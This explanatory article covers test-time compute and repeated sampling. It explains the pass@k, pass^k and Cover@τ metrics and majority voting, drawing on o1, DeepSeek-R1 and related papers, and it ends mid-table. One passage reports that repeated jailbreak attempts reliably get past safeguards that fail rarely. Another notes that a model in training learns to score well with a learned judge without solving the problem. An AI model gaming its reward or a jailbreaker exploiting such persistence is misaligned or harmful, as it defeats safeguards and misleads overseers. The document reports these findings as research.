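# Test-time compute and repeated sampling: when does success after many attempts count as a capability?

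## What is test-time compute, and what did o1 change?

Test-time compute, which some writers call inference compute, is the computation a language model uses to answer a question after its training is finished. It is usually measured in tokens (the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes), money or time. For years AI companies improved their models mainly by training larger networks on more text. In September 2024 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced o1, a model that scored higher in mathematics the longer it worked on each question. Models of this kind have since become standard, so a model can now have many scores on the same test, depending on how much it may write and how many tries it gets. Researchers disagree about what those scores show.

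### Sampling an answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 7%, with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (the numbers are invented). A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

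P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Because the draws are random, the model can give different answers to the same question. In the example, it would name Sydney in about one run in fourteen. An attempt is one complete answer drawn this way, and pass@1 is the average chance that a single attempt is correct.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. At temperature 1 the program uses the model's probabilities as they stand, below 1 it gives the likelier tokens extra weight, and at 0 it always takes the likeliest. Temperature 0 works badly for measuring models that write long answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its R1 models, reports that always taking the likeliest token made the models repeat themselves more and made scores vary widely between versions of the same model. DeepSeek's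 researchers instead drew 64 answers to each competition problem at temperature 0.6 and averaged the results. The resulting pass@1 score estimates the probability that a single attempt succeeds.

### Longer answers and more answers

A base model is a model trained only to predict text. It does roughly the same amount of work for every token, so a short answer gets little computation however hard the question is. Writing out its working first gives the model more computation to reach an answer. This intermediate text is called the chain of thought, and each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next. A prompt can be enough to produce a chain of thought. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, mention the instruction "Let's think step by step", which researchers were using in 2022. Developers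 train a reasoning model, usually by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Raschka (2026), in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, points out that "reasoning" here refers to the written trace and should not suggest that these models literally reason as people do.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that on 366 problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, the R1 model wrote an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem and solved 61.8%. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without this training, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. The two models also differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap in scores came from the extra tokens. R1 adjusted the length of its thinking without being told to, from under 100 tokens for a sum like 1+1 to more than 18,000 for the hardest problems.

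A system can use more computation on a question in two ways, which Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) calls serial and parallel, the names now in general use. Serial compute extends a single attempt, in which later steps can use or correct earlier ones. Parallel compute produces several independent attempts. These can run at the same time, which reduces waiting, but the system must then choose one answer without knowing which is correct. It can do this, for example, by majority voting (also called consensus), which submits the most common answer, or by having a second model score the attempts.

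Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tried both serial and parallel compute on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. With serial compute, accuracy on mathematics problems rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens. With parallel compute, the model reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. That run used the equivalent of 256 attempts per question, with up to 64,000 thinking tokens each, and a learned scoring model to choose among them. This allowed about 16 million tokens per question, but actual use was probably lower, since Anthropic found that Claude generally stopped short of its budget on the mathematics problems. The released model did not include parallel sampling, so customers could not use the system that scored 84.8%.

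### The o1 announcement

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* appeared on 12 September 2024 and set the pattern for later work. Two charts near the top show o1's accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question exam for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. One chart plots pass@1 against the compute used for reinforcement learning during training, and the other plots it against the compute used for thinking at test time. Accuracy rises smoothly in both.

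Both charts have a logarithmic compute axis, on which each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor. If going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens adds 20 points, then on a straight line the next 20 points require 100,000 tokens in total. The improvement is predictable, but each additional token adds less accuracy than the one before. The line must also flatten eventually, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

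The second chart showed what was new about o1, which improved when it worked longer within a single attempt. Majority voting was already familiar, and it did little for an ordinary model on problems like these. In the announcement's appendix, GPT-4o scores 9.3% on a single attempt and 13.4% with a majority vote over 64 attempts.

The announcement then gives three results for o1 on the 2024 AIME. o1 averaged 74% (11.1 out of 15) with one attempt per problem, 83% (12.5) by consensus among 64 attempts, and 93% (13.9) when a learned scoring function re-ranked 1,000 attempts. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, a figure that matches neither number in the appendix.

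The three scores measure different things. The 74% is what a user who asks once should expect, at least on the highest compute setting. OpenAI used that setting for its tests unless it stated otherwise. The 83% requires the correct answer to be more common than any single wrong one, which can happen even if most attempts fail. The 93% measures o1 and a second model together, because o1 had to produce a correct answer at least once in a thousand attempts and the second model had to rank it first. OpenAI used this last result to compare o1 with people, writing that the score of 13.9 "places it among the top 500 students nationally". The announcement's opening sentence repeats the ranking without mentioning the thousand attempts, though a student takes the exam only once.

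Extra attempts do not always help. On the GPQA questions, taking the consensus of 64 answers raised o1's score only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and on the biology questions among them, the score fell from 69.2% to 68.4%.

The announcement also reports three scores for one model in programming. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on coding and tested it on the problems of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the limits human contestants faced, which were ten hours for six problems and 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many more programs than it could submit and chose among them using the public test cases, tests the model had written, and a learned scorer. This earned 213 points, around the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 programs at random would have earned 156. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection by the system, the score rose to 362, above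 the threshold for a gold medal. The successful programs were then picked out by the olympiad's own grader, which had the correct answers.

### How the training works, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero

OpenAI credited o1 to "large-scale reinforcement learning" and described the method only in general terms. A detailed public recipe came four months later from DeepSeek. The technique is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, and it suits problems whose answers a program can check. DeepSeek started from a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, gave it no worked solutions to imitate, and called the result DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Guo and colleagues give the settings. Training repeats four steps:

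1. Sample attempts. The current model writes 16 attempts at each question, at temperature 1.
2. Check the answers. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the code against tests, and rewards the attempts that pass. A second reward goes to attempts that keep the thinking and the answer in their proper places. Nothing scores the chain of thought itself.
3. Raise the probability of the rewarded attempts. The algorithm compares each attempt with the other 15 and adjusts the model so that the better ones become more likely and the worse ones less so.
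4. Repeat with the adjusted model.

The comparison in the third step uses a simple formula. If r is an attempt's reward, its "advantage" is

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

If 4 of the 16 attempts at a question are correct, and only the reward for correctness counts, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. Two other terms in the update formula keep the model from changing too much at once. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards all equal the mean, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question in that round. Training can reinforce a correct answer only after the model happens to produce one, which is partly why people dispute whether RLVR adds ability or makes existing ability reliable.

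DeepSeek ran 10,400 such rounds with 32 questions in each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. It did not use learned models to judge answers to the reasoning problems because, in its experience, a model in training finds ways to score well with such a judge without solving the problem. Answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although no reward depended on length. The model began to check earlier steps and change its approach in its chains of thought, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent. After about 8,200 rounds, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped.

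The first version of *DeepSeek-R1*, from January 2025, reports that R1-Zero's pass@1 on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the consensus of 64 samples raised the final score to 86.7%. The table compares these results with those in OpenAI's appendix and those of DeepSeek-R1, the more polished model that DeepSeek built with additional training stages.

| AIME 2024, per cent correct | One attempt | Consensus of 64 |
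|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | 13.4 |
| o1 | 74.4 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (January 2025) | 71.0 | 86.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 86.7 |

o1 scores 3.4 points higher than R1-Zero on a single attempt but 3.4 points lower on the vote, so which model is better at the AIME depends on how many attempts each one gets. This reversal is weak evidence, though, because the two 2024 AIME papers had only 30 problems in all, and the gap on the vote comes to one problem. The single-attempt result also changed when Guo and colleagues published the work in *Nature* in September 2025. They reported a pass@1 of 77.9% for R1-Zero and left its consensus score at 86.7%, which puts it ahead of o1 on both measures.

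Mixed comparisons soon became common, and they are easy to misread. *Budget for Reasoning to the Token*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, ranks Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80.0% on AIME 2024, achieved with parallel attempts, below o1's consensus score of 83.3%. Using o1's single-attempt score of 74.4% instead would have put Claude ahead.

### Effort settings in late 2026

By late 2026, test-time compute had become an ordinary product setting. o1 offered three levels of effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026, have five or six, according to Raschka, and the one called Ultra divides a task among four subagents, copies of the model that work in parallel. On Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, users cannot switch thinking off. The model determines when and how much to think, and the user chooses among five levels of effort that control how deeply it thinks, with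 "high" as the default. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* says that at the upper levels the model sometimes starts subagents to review its own work, and that these can account for a large part of the cost. A single reply can run to 128,000 tokens, for about five dollars. Eight such replies exceed a million tokens, and a long job involves many replies, so any paying customer can now use token budgets that were confined to laboratory experiments in early 2025.

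One model can give better answers than another while using fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* reports that Fable 5 at lower effort often matched or beat earlier models at their highest effort. An effort level with the same name also stands for a different amount of thinking on each model, so Anthropic's prompting guide for Claude Fable 5.1 advises developers who have already compared the levels on Fable 5 to compare them again.

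## What does a score from many attempts measure?

The scores in OpenAI's o1 announcement came from one attempt at each question, from 64 or from 1,000, and one programming score came from 10,000 submissions. The effect of extra attempts is easiest to see on a single problem. Suppose a model solves the problem with the same probability p on every attempt, and no attempt can see the others. The chance that k attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^k. Researchers call the chance that at least one of them succeeds pass@k:

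pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model's chance of success on each attempt, p, is 0.01, its chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The chance is also about 63% for 1,000 attempts at p = 0.001, and for any other small p when the number of attempts, k, equals 1/p. Three times as many attempts raise it to 95%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) took the pass@k measure from a 2019 paper by Kulal and colleagues and made it standard for programming. Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public code, on 164 Python problems they had written by hand. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% when one success in 100 attempts was enough.

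The problems varied widely in difficulty. The paper shows three that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. By the formula, Codex has an 84% chance of solving the second at least once in ten attempts, and a 5% chance of solving the third. With a hundred attempts, its chance on the third rises to 39%.

A programmer who asks for a function often has no tests for it yet, so they can't tell which of 100 attempts works. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k is the score of a system in which an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best of the k attempts. An oracle, or oracle verifier, is a judge that is never wrong, such as an answer key. Systems that choose with weaker judges usually score well below pass@k.

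### Estimating pass@k

Nobody knows p in advance, so researchers estimate pass@k from a sample of n attempts, of which c succeed. The obvious method, putting c/n into the formula in place of p, gives too low a score on average. If p is 0.1, the true pass@10 is 65%, but estimates made this way from ten attempts average 49%. As p increases from zero, pass@k rises steeply and then flattens, so an unlucky sample lowers the estimate more than a lucky one raises it.

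Chen and colleagues used a formula that is right on average:

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and the fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose that 2 of 10 attempts succeed and we want pass@3. Ten attempts form 120 groups of three, and 56 of those contain only failures. The estimate is therefore 1 − 56/120, or 53%, whereas the obvious method gives 49%. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per problem to estimate pass@k for k up to 100. The extra attempts reduce the noise, since each problem can only score 0 or 1 when n equals k.

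The formula can give the same estimate for a very hard problem and an impossible one. If none of the n attempts succeeds, the estimate is zero for every k up to n, whether p is one in a million or exactly zero.

The number n also has to count complete, independent attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes evaluations of coding agents, which are models that read, edit and run code over many steps. These evaluations use the number of tests for one submission as n and the number of tests passed as c. A program that passes 4 of its 10 tests then gets a pass@5 of 97.6%, and one that passes 2 of 5 gets 100%, although neither program works. In the paper's simulated benchmark, this mistake raised agents' scores from between 0 and 12% to between 96% and 98%. The simulation doesn't show how common the mistake is.

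Scores for different values of k may also come from different settings of the same model. For one of the smaller Codex models, the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. The extra variety at 0.8 helps when a single success is enough, but it makes each attempt less likely to succeed. If a developer reports both scores at their best temperatures, no single setting achieves both.

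### When every attempt has to succeed

In some jobs, one success among many failures is worth little. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests models as customer-service agents for a shop and an airline. The agent talks to a customer, played by another language model, and changes orders or bookings under a written policy. A program then compares the company's database with the one correct final state. A business needs the right result every time it handles the same kind of request, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. For a single task with success probability p, it is p^k, which can be estimated from c successes in n attempts as C(c, k) / C(n, k).

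| Chance of success per attempt | pass@10 | pass^10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| 10% | 65.1% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 100.0% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 100.0% | 90.4% |

A model that succeeds half the time gets nearly the same score on pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, as a model that succeeds 99 times in 100. Its score on pass^10, the chance that all ten attempts succeed, is close to zero, as is the score of a model that succeeds once in 100.

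GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, was only about 25%. Yao and colleagues rightly present this drop as a sign of inconsistency. The two scores also show that GPT-4o's success rate varied widely between tasks. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. To reach 25%, it must have succeeded nearly every time on some tasks and much less often on others.

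Newer models have improved faster in accuracy than in reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found only small improvements in reliability. One of their measures of consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the model's success rate on a task. It equals 1 if the model always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time at every task. A model that never succeeds would get a perfect score, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy. Their overall reliability score also covers rephrased requests, faulty tools and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, so it is much broader than pass^k.

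### Why coverage climbs slowly

Coverage is the share of problems in a set that at least one of k attempts solves. Its expected value is the mean of pass@k over those problems. Drawing huge numbers of attempts goes back at least to AlphaCode, a competitive programming system that DeepMind announced in 2022. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that AlphaCode's results were still improving at a million samples per problem. AlphaCode also varied the tags in its prompts to make the samples more diverse.

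Brown and colleagues measured coverage on five sets of problems: two of math word problems (GSM8K and the harder MATH), one of mathematical statements to prove in the proof-checking language Lean, one of programming-contest problems (CodeContests), and one of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software (SWE-bench Lite). On the first four, they drew 10,000 attempts per problem from each of two Llama 3 models made by Meta. On SWE-bench Lite, they drew up to 250 attempts per problem from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, and each attempt was a whole session of reading and editing code.

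Coverage rose steadily on all five. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. This comparison favors repeated sampling because the benchmark's grading tests identified the successes among the 250 attempts. Those tests come from the fix that the software's developers eventually made, so a programmer with a new bug would not have them.

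The gains were largest for weak models. Pythia-160M, a very small open model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests. All the Pythia models stayed at zero on CodeContests even after 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained less code.

Several attempts with a cheap model can also cost less than one with an expensive model. At 2024 prices, five attempts per issue with DeepSeek's model solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51. Giving two models the same number of attempts therefore doesn't give them the same budget. When Brown and colleagues gave two Llama models the same total computation, the smaller one had higher coverage on both sets of word problems and on the Lean proofs, but the larger one was nearly always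 ahead on the contest problems.

In many of these experiments, coverage rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. This is surprisingly slow, because if each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially. If 10 attempts cut that chance to a half, 20 cut it to a quarter and 100 to about a thousandth. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found this exponential decline on each problem in Brown and colleagues' data. Averaged over all the problems, however, failure declined only as a power law, in proportion to k raised to a fixed negative power.

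Their explanation is that p varies widely across problems and is tiny for many of them. The model solves the easy problems within a few attempts. Further progress depends first on problems it solves once in a thousand attempts, then on those it solves once in a hundred thousand.

A short derivation shows where the power law comes from. Suppose that p varies across problems according to a Beta(a, b) distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with density

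f(p) = p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) / B(a, b)

The constant B(a, b) makes the total probability equal 1. A small value of a puts many problems close to p = 0. To get the average failure rate after k attempts, we multiply f(p) by (1 − p)^k and integrate from 0 to 1. The multiplication only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + k − 1, so the integral is another Beta constant:

mean failure = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)]

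Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large k, the second ratio approaches k^(−a), which gives

mean failure ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] × k^(−a)

If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then a and b are both 1 and the mean failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts leave 10% of the problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1%. If a is smaller, the failure rate falls much more slowly as k grows. The next table compares two imaginary benchmarks on which a model has the same pass@1. Every problem in the first has p = 1/6, while p in the second follows a Beta(0.2, 1) distribution, whose mean is also 1/6.

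| Attempts | Coverage if every p is 1/6 | Coverage if p varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 83.8% | 42.7% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 63.5% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 85.4% |

On the second benchmark, a quarter of the problems have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being solved on a single attempt. Each tenfold increase in attempts removes only about 37% of the remaining failures.

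The Beta distribution is just a convenient example. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, average failure follows a power law with exponent a exactly when the density of problems near p = 0 behaves like p^(a − 1). If no problem is harder than some fixed level, as when all are equally hard, average failure declines exponentially instead.

For the Pythia models on MATH, the fitted exponent grew with model size, from 0.19 for the smallest to 0.37 for the largest. The fits use the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the share of problems left unsolved when coverage is high. Halving it takes about 36 times as many attempts for the smallest model and about 6.5 times as many for the largest. A larger model therefore starts with higher coverage and also gains more from each tenfold increase in attempts.

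The same mathematics applies to jailbreaking, which means getting an AI model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. An attacker needs only one success, so a safeguard that fails once in a thousand attempts gives little protection against someone who can try 10,000 times. Schaeffer and colleagues also analysed jailbreak attempts and found that, for most models, attackers' coverage of 159 harmful requests followed a power law. Coverage rose faster for Llama 3 8B Instruct because every request succeeded within the sampling limit, leaving no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

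Schaeffer and colleagues also use this account to forecast coverage. They estimate how p is distributed across the problems and calculate the coverage curve from that, instead of extending the curve directly. On artificial data with a known answer, the relative error in the exponent was about ten times smaller than with the usual method. The forecast still relies on an assumption about problems that the model never solved in the sample. If p is exactly zero for some of them, coverage will level off below 100%, and the sample would not be enough to detect this.

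The slope of a coverage curve depends on the test as well as the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws appear partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to write about striking patterns. If similar numbers of problems have a single-attempt success rate between 1/10 and 1/100, between 1/100 and 1/1,000, and so on, each tenfold increase in attempts adds about the same number of percentage points to coverage. Coverage then forms a straight line on a logarithmic axis, as accuracy roughly does in OpenAI's o1 charts. Those charts plot single attempts, so repeated guessing didn't cause the pattern there. We therefore can't tell from the line's shape alone whether extra computation improved the model's thinking or just gave it more chances.

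### When a lucky guess counts as a solution

The title *Large Language Monkeys* refers to the idea that monkeys typing at random forever would eventually produce any given text. As Brown and colleagues note, any model that gives every text a nonzero probability would reach 100% coverage with unlimited attempts. Luck begins to matter after fewer attempts when there are fewer possible answers to guess from.

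Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picks one at random has p = 0.001 on every problem. The probability that at least one of 1,000 picks is right is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, compared with only 6% for 64 picks. With 1,000 picks per problem, the program would "solve" an average of 19 of the 30 problems from 2024 without reading them, while GPT-4o solved 9.3% of them with single attempts. OpenAI's result of 93% from 1,000 attempts was not inflated by lucky guesses in this way, because a learned scoring function had to choose one answer to each problem without the answer key, which would not have helped a program that guessed at random.

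Random guessing succeeds after far fewer attempts on multiple-choice tests. The GPQA science questions have four options each, so 32 random picks include the right one 99.99% of the time. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses pass@k, with k up to 32, to measure how widely a model explores, and its tests include AIME problems and the hardest GPQA questions. A model can raise its pass@32 on the GPQA questions just by spreading its answers over more of the options. On AIME problems, 32 random picks succeed only 3% of the time, so a gain there is better evidence of capability.

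Random guessing is very unlikely to produce a correct answer when the answer is long. A keyboard with 50 keys can produce about 10^34 different strings of 20 characters, and most useful programs and proofs are longer than that. A Lean proof that a model finds once in 10,000 attempts is therefore not the result of random guessing, although the model may have tried many poor ideas first.

Word problems lie in between, since their answers are short but can be almost any number. To check whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct had reasoned its way to its correct answers on GSM8K, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought that ended in the expected answer and judged 96 of them valid. Even on problems the model solved in at most 10% of attempts, 11 of 15 chains were valid and only one was faulty. This is good evidence that rare successes can come from real reasoning, but these hard cases covered just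 five problems.

The other three of those 15 chains belonged to a problem with a mistake in its answer key. The smaller Llama model gave the key's wrong answer at least three times in 10,000 attempts. The larger one never did, and this was the only GSM8K problem for which it got no credit. With enough attempts, a model can thus get credit on a faulty question by giving the same wrong answer as the key.

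Software tests can also pass an incorrect solution by chance. When Brown and colleagues ran the SWE-bench Lite tests repeatedly on the same code, they got inconsistent results for 11.3% of the issues. Each new attempt is another chance for an incorrect solution to pass, though removing these issues left the overall results similar. On CodeContests, by contrast, the tests for 35 of the 122 problems with Python solutions rejected at least one program that the dataset lists as correct, often because they accepted only one of several valid outputs.

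### Requiring a minimum reliability

One way to reduce the influence of luck is to count a problem as solved only if the model solves it often enough. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, an earlier paper with the same main title as Jiang and colleagues', propose a measure called Cover@τ. The threshold τ (the Greek letter tau) is a number between 0 and 1, and

Cover@τ = the share of problems for which p is at least τ

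A Cover@0.2 of 30%, for example, means the model solves 30% of the problems in at least a fifth of its attempts at each. Researchers estimate p for each problem from many attempts, then plot the curve as τ rises from 0 to 1. Low thresholds show how many problems the model solves at least occasionally, and high thresholds show how many it solves reliably. Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge a similar measure from 2024, G-Pass@k, which its developers used mainly at thresholds of 0.5 and above.

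Cover@τ contains all the information in pass@k. To prove this, Dragoi and colleagues start with one problem and treat pass@k as a function of p. The function is zero at p = 0, and its slope at any point τ is k(1 − τ)^(k − 1). A function that starts at zero equals the sum of its slopes up to p, so

1 − (1 − p)^k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) dτ, from τ = 0 to τ = p

The upper limit can be 1 instead of p if we count only those values of τ that do not exceed p. Averaging over all problems then replaces "τ does not exceed p" with the share of problems for which this is true, which is Cover@τ. The result is

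pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) × Cover@τ dτ, from τ = 0 to τ = 1

pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) that form a Beta(1, k) distribution. When k is 1, all thresholds have equal weight, so pass@1 is the area under the Cover@τ curve. As k grows, the weight moves towards zero. At k = 100, more than 99% of it lies below τ = 0.05, so pass@100 depends almost entirely on the part of the curve where the required success rate is below one in 20. pass^k is also a weighted average of Cover@τ, but its weights, kτ^(k − 1), move towards τ = 1 as k grows.

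Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the difference with two imaginary models. Model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while Model B always solves half of the problems and never the other half. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. With ten attempts per problem, A's coverage rises to 99.9%, while B's stays at 50% and would not rise with more attempts. On Cover@τ, A scores 100% up to τ = 0.5 and 0% above it, and B scores 50% at every threshold above zero.

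If a reliable checker is available and easy to run, A is the better model to use, since it will soon produce a correct answer to any question in the set. Without a checker, A's answer to each question is as likely to be wrong as right. B is then more useful, provided the user can learn which kinds of problem it gets right. A's pass@k is higher for every k above 1, so pass@k alone would not show B's advantage. A model that is at least as good at every threshold is also at least as good on pass@k for every k, so comparing models at every threshold can't hide an advantage in pass@k.

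Dragoi and colleagues then applied the measure to real models. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and trained copies of it with several forms of RLVR. They call the starting model the base model, although its makers had already trained it to follow instructions. The problems came from OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated mathematics problems, which the model is less likely to have seen before. For each of five topics, they trained on one kind of problem and tested on a different kind to see whether the improvement carried over.

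The clearest results came from a set of probability problems. On problems like those used in training, the starting model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts. But the test set contained only 30 different answers, so 100 random picks from those 30 would include the right one 97% of the time. On the Cover@τ curve, the starting model's score had already fallen sharply at τ = 0.2.

On the unfamiliar kind of probability problem, all the models did badly with one attempt, but at large k the starting model was well ahead of the trained ones. This kind of crossing is part of the dispute over what RLVR adds to a model. The starting model also leads on the Cover@τ curve for thresholds below 0.01. Its score then drops steeply, and the lead is gone once the threshold reaches 0.025, or one success in 40 attempts.

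Averaged over the five topics, the trained models were ahead even at a moderate threshold, and the gap was wider at a high one:

| OMEGA, unfamiliar problems, per cent | pass@1 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.3 | 14.9 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | 17.9 | 22.7 | 12.0 |
| GSPO | 18.0 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| PPO | 18.4 | 22.7 | 13.7 |
| KL-Cov | 28.3 | 33.6 | 23.3 |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 17.0 | 20.9 | 11.9 |

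The starting model solved about 15% of the problems at least one time in five (Cover@0.2), but only 1% at least four times in five. After training with GRPO, the form of RLVR that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, the model solved about half as many problems at the higher threshold as at the lower one. KL-Cov, which adds a penalty that keeps the model's answers from becoming too alike, did best on all three measures.

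The choice of threshold can change which training method looks best. GRPO scored higher than GSPO at a threshold of 0.2 but lower at 0.8. On integration problems from another collection, Reasoning Gym, GRPO scored 66.0% and KL-Cov 62.0% at 0.2, but at 0.8 KL-Cov led with 56.3% to GRPO's 48.7%.

These results support the claim that guessing can raise pass@k at large k, at least on problems with few possible answers. They come from one small model and a narrow range of generated problems, so the sizes of the gaps may not hold elsewhere. Cover@τ also depends only on the final answer, as Dragoi and colleagues acknowledge, so a model can pass the threshold with faulty reasoning. To rule out random guessing, τ must be higher than the success rate of guessing, which is about 0.033 with 30 possible answers and 0.5 on a yes-or-no question.

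A high threshold can instead understate what a model can do when the answer is hard to guess. Suppose a model finds a Lean proof in one of 1,000 attempts. At τ = 0.2, the problem counts as unsolved, even though the proof is as valid as one the model could produce every time and a proof checker can automatically discard the 999 failures.

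## How can a system pick the right attempt without an answer key?

After OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, an online discussion of its scores turned to what counts as a fair test. One commenter called it cheating to report pass@k for any k above 1, because the answer key then helps select the correct attempt. The fair alternative is best-of-k, where the system makes k attempts and submits the one it ranks highest. Another commenter replied that pass@k is fair when answers are easy to check, as when a programmer can quickly see that code works. A further reply pointed out that programming tasks rarely come with complete formal requirements, and that anyone with a perfect checker can build it into the system and report a single answer.

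The objection holds for questions that only the examiner can mark, because a user can't find the correct attempt among the wrong ones. If the user can run the same check as the examiner, the reply is right. This is the case for 3SAT, a logic puzzle that asks for true-or-false values satisfying a long list of conditions. The values can be hard to find, but a short program can quickly test a proposed answer.

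In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, Balachandran, Chen and colleagues gave models five attempts at each of 800 such puzzles. GPT-4o solved 13.0% on an average attempt and 35.1% when one success in five was enough. For o1, the scores were 88.9% and 98.4%. Any user could get the higher scores by running the checking program on each attempt.

On the GPQA science questions, by contrast, five attempts raised GPT-4o's score from 48.1% to 74.2%, only 3.5 points below the best reasoning model's single-attempt average. The higher score is weak evidence that GPT-4o produced answers worth selecting, because five random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 76% of the time. Balachandran and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a model that learned to pick out GPT-4o's best answers could nearly match the best reasoning model. They also call these scores "best-of-n",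 although they used the answer key to pick the best answers, so readers who see the term need to check how the answers were selected.

### Majority voting

The simplest way to choose without a key is to take the answer that the most attempts reach. Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) and tested it with 40 attempts at each question. They expected correct lines of reasoning to agree on the answer more often than mistaken ones, which can go wrong in many different ways. On the GSM8K word problems, the method raised the score of PaLM-540B, a large Google model, from 56.5% to 74.4%, and that of the much smaller UL2-20B from 4.1% to 7.3%.

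Voting works only if the system can detect when two answers are the same. That is easy for numbers and multiple-choice options, but two essays or programs almost never match word for word.

A more basic limit is that voting selects the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. As the number of attempts grows, each answer's share of the vote approaches the model's probability of giving that answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time on each of two problems. The most common wrong answer has a probability of 25% on Problem A and 40% on Problem B, and the remaining attempts are scattered over many rare answers. With enough attempts, voting will almost certainly select the right answer on Problem A and the wrong one on Problem B.

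| Attempts | At least one is right (A and B) | Vote is right on A | Vote is right on B |
|---|---|---|---|
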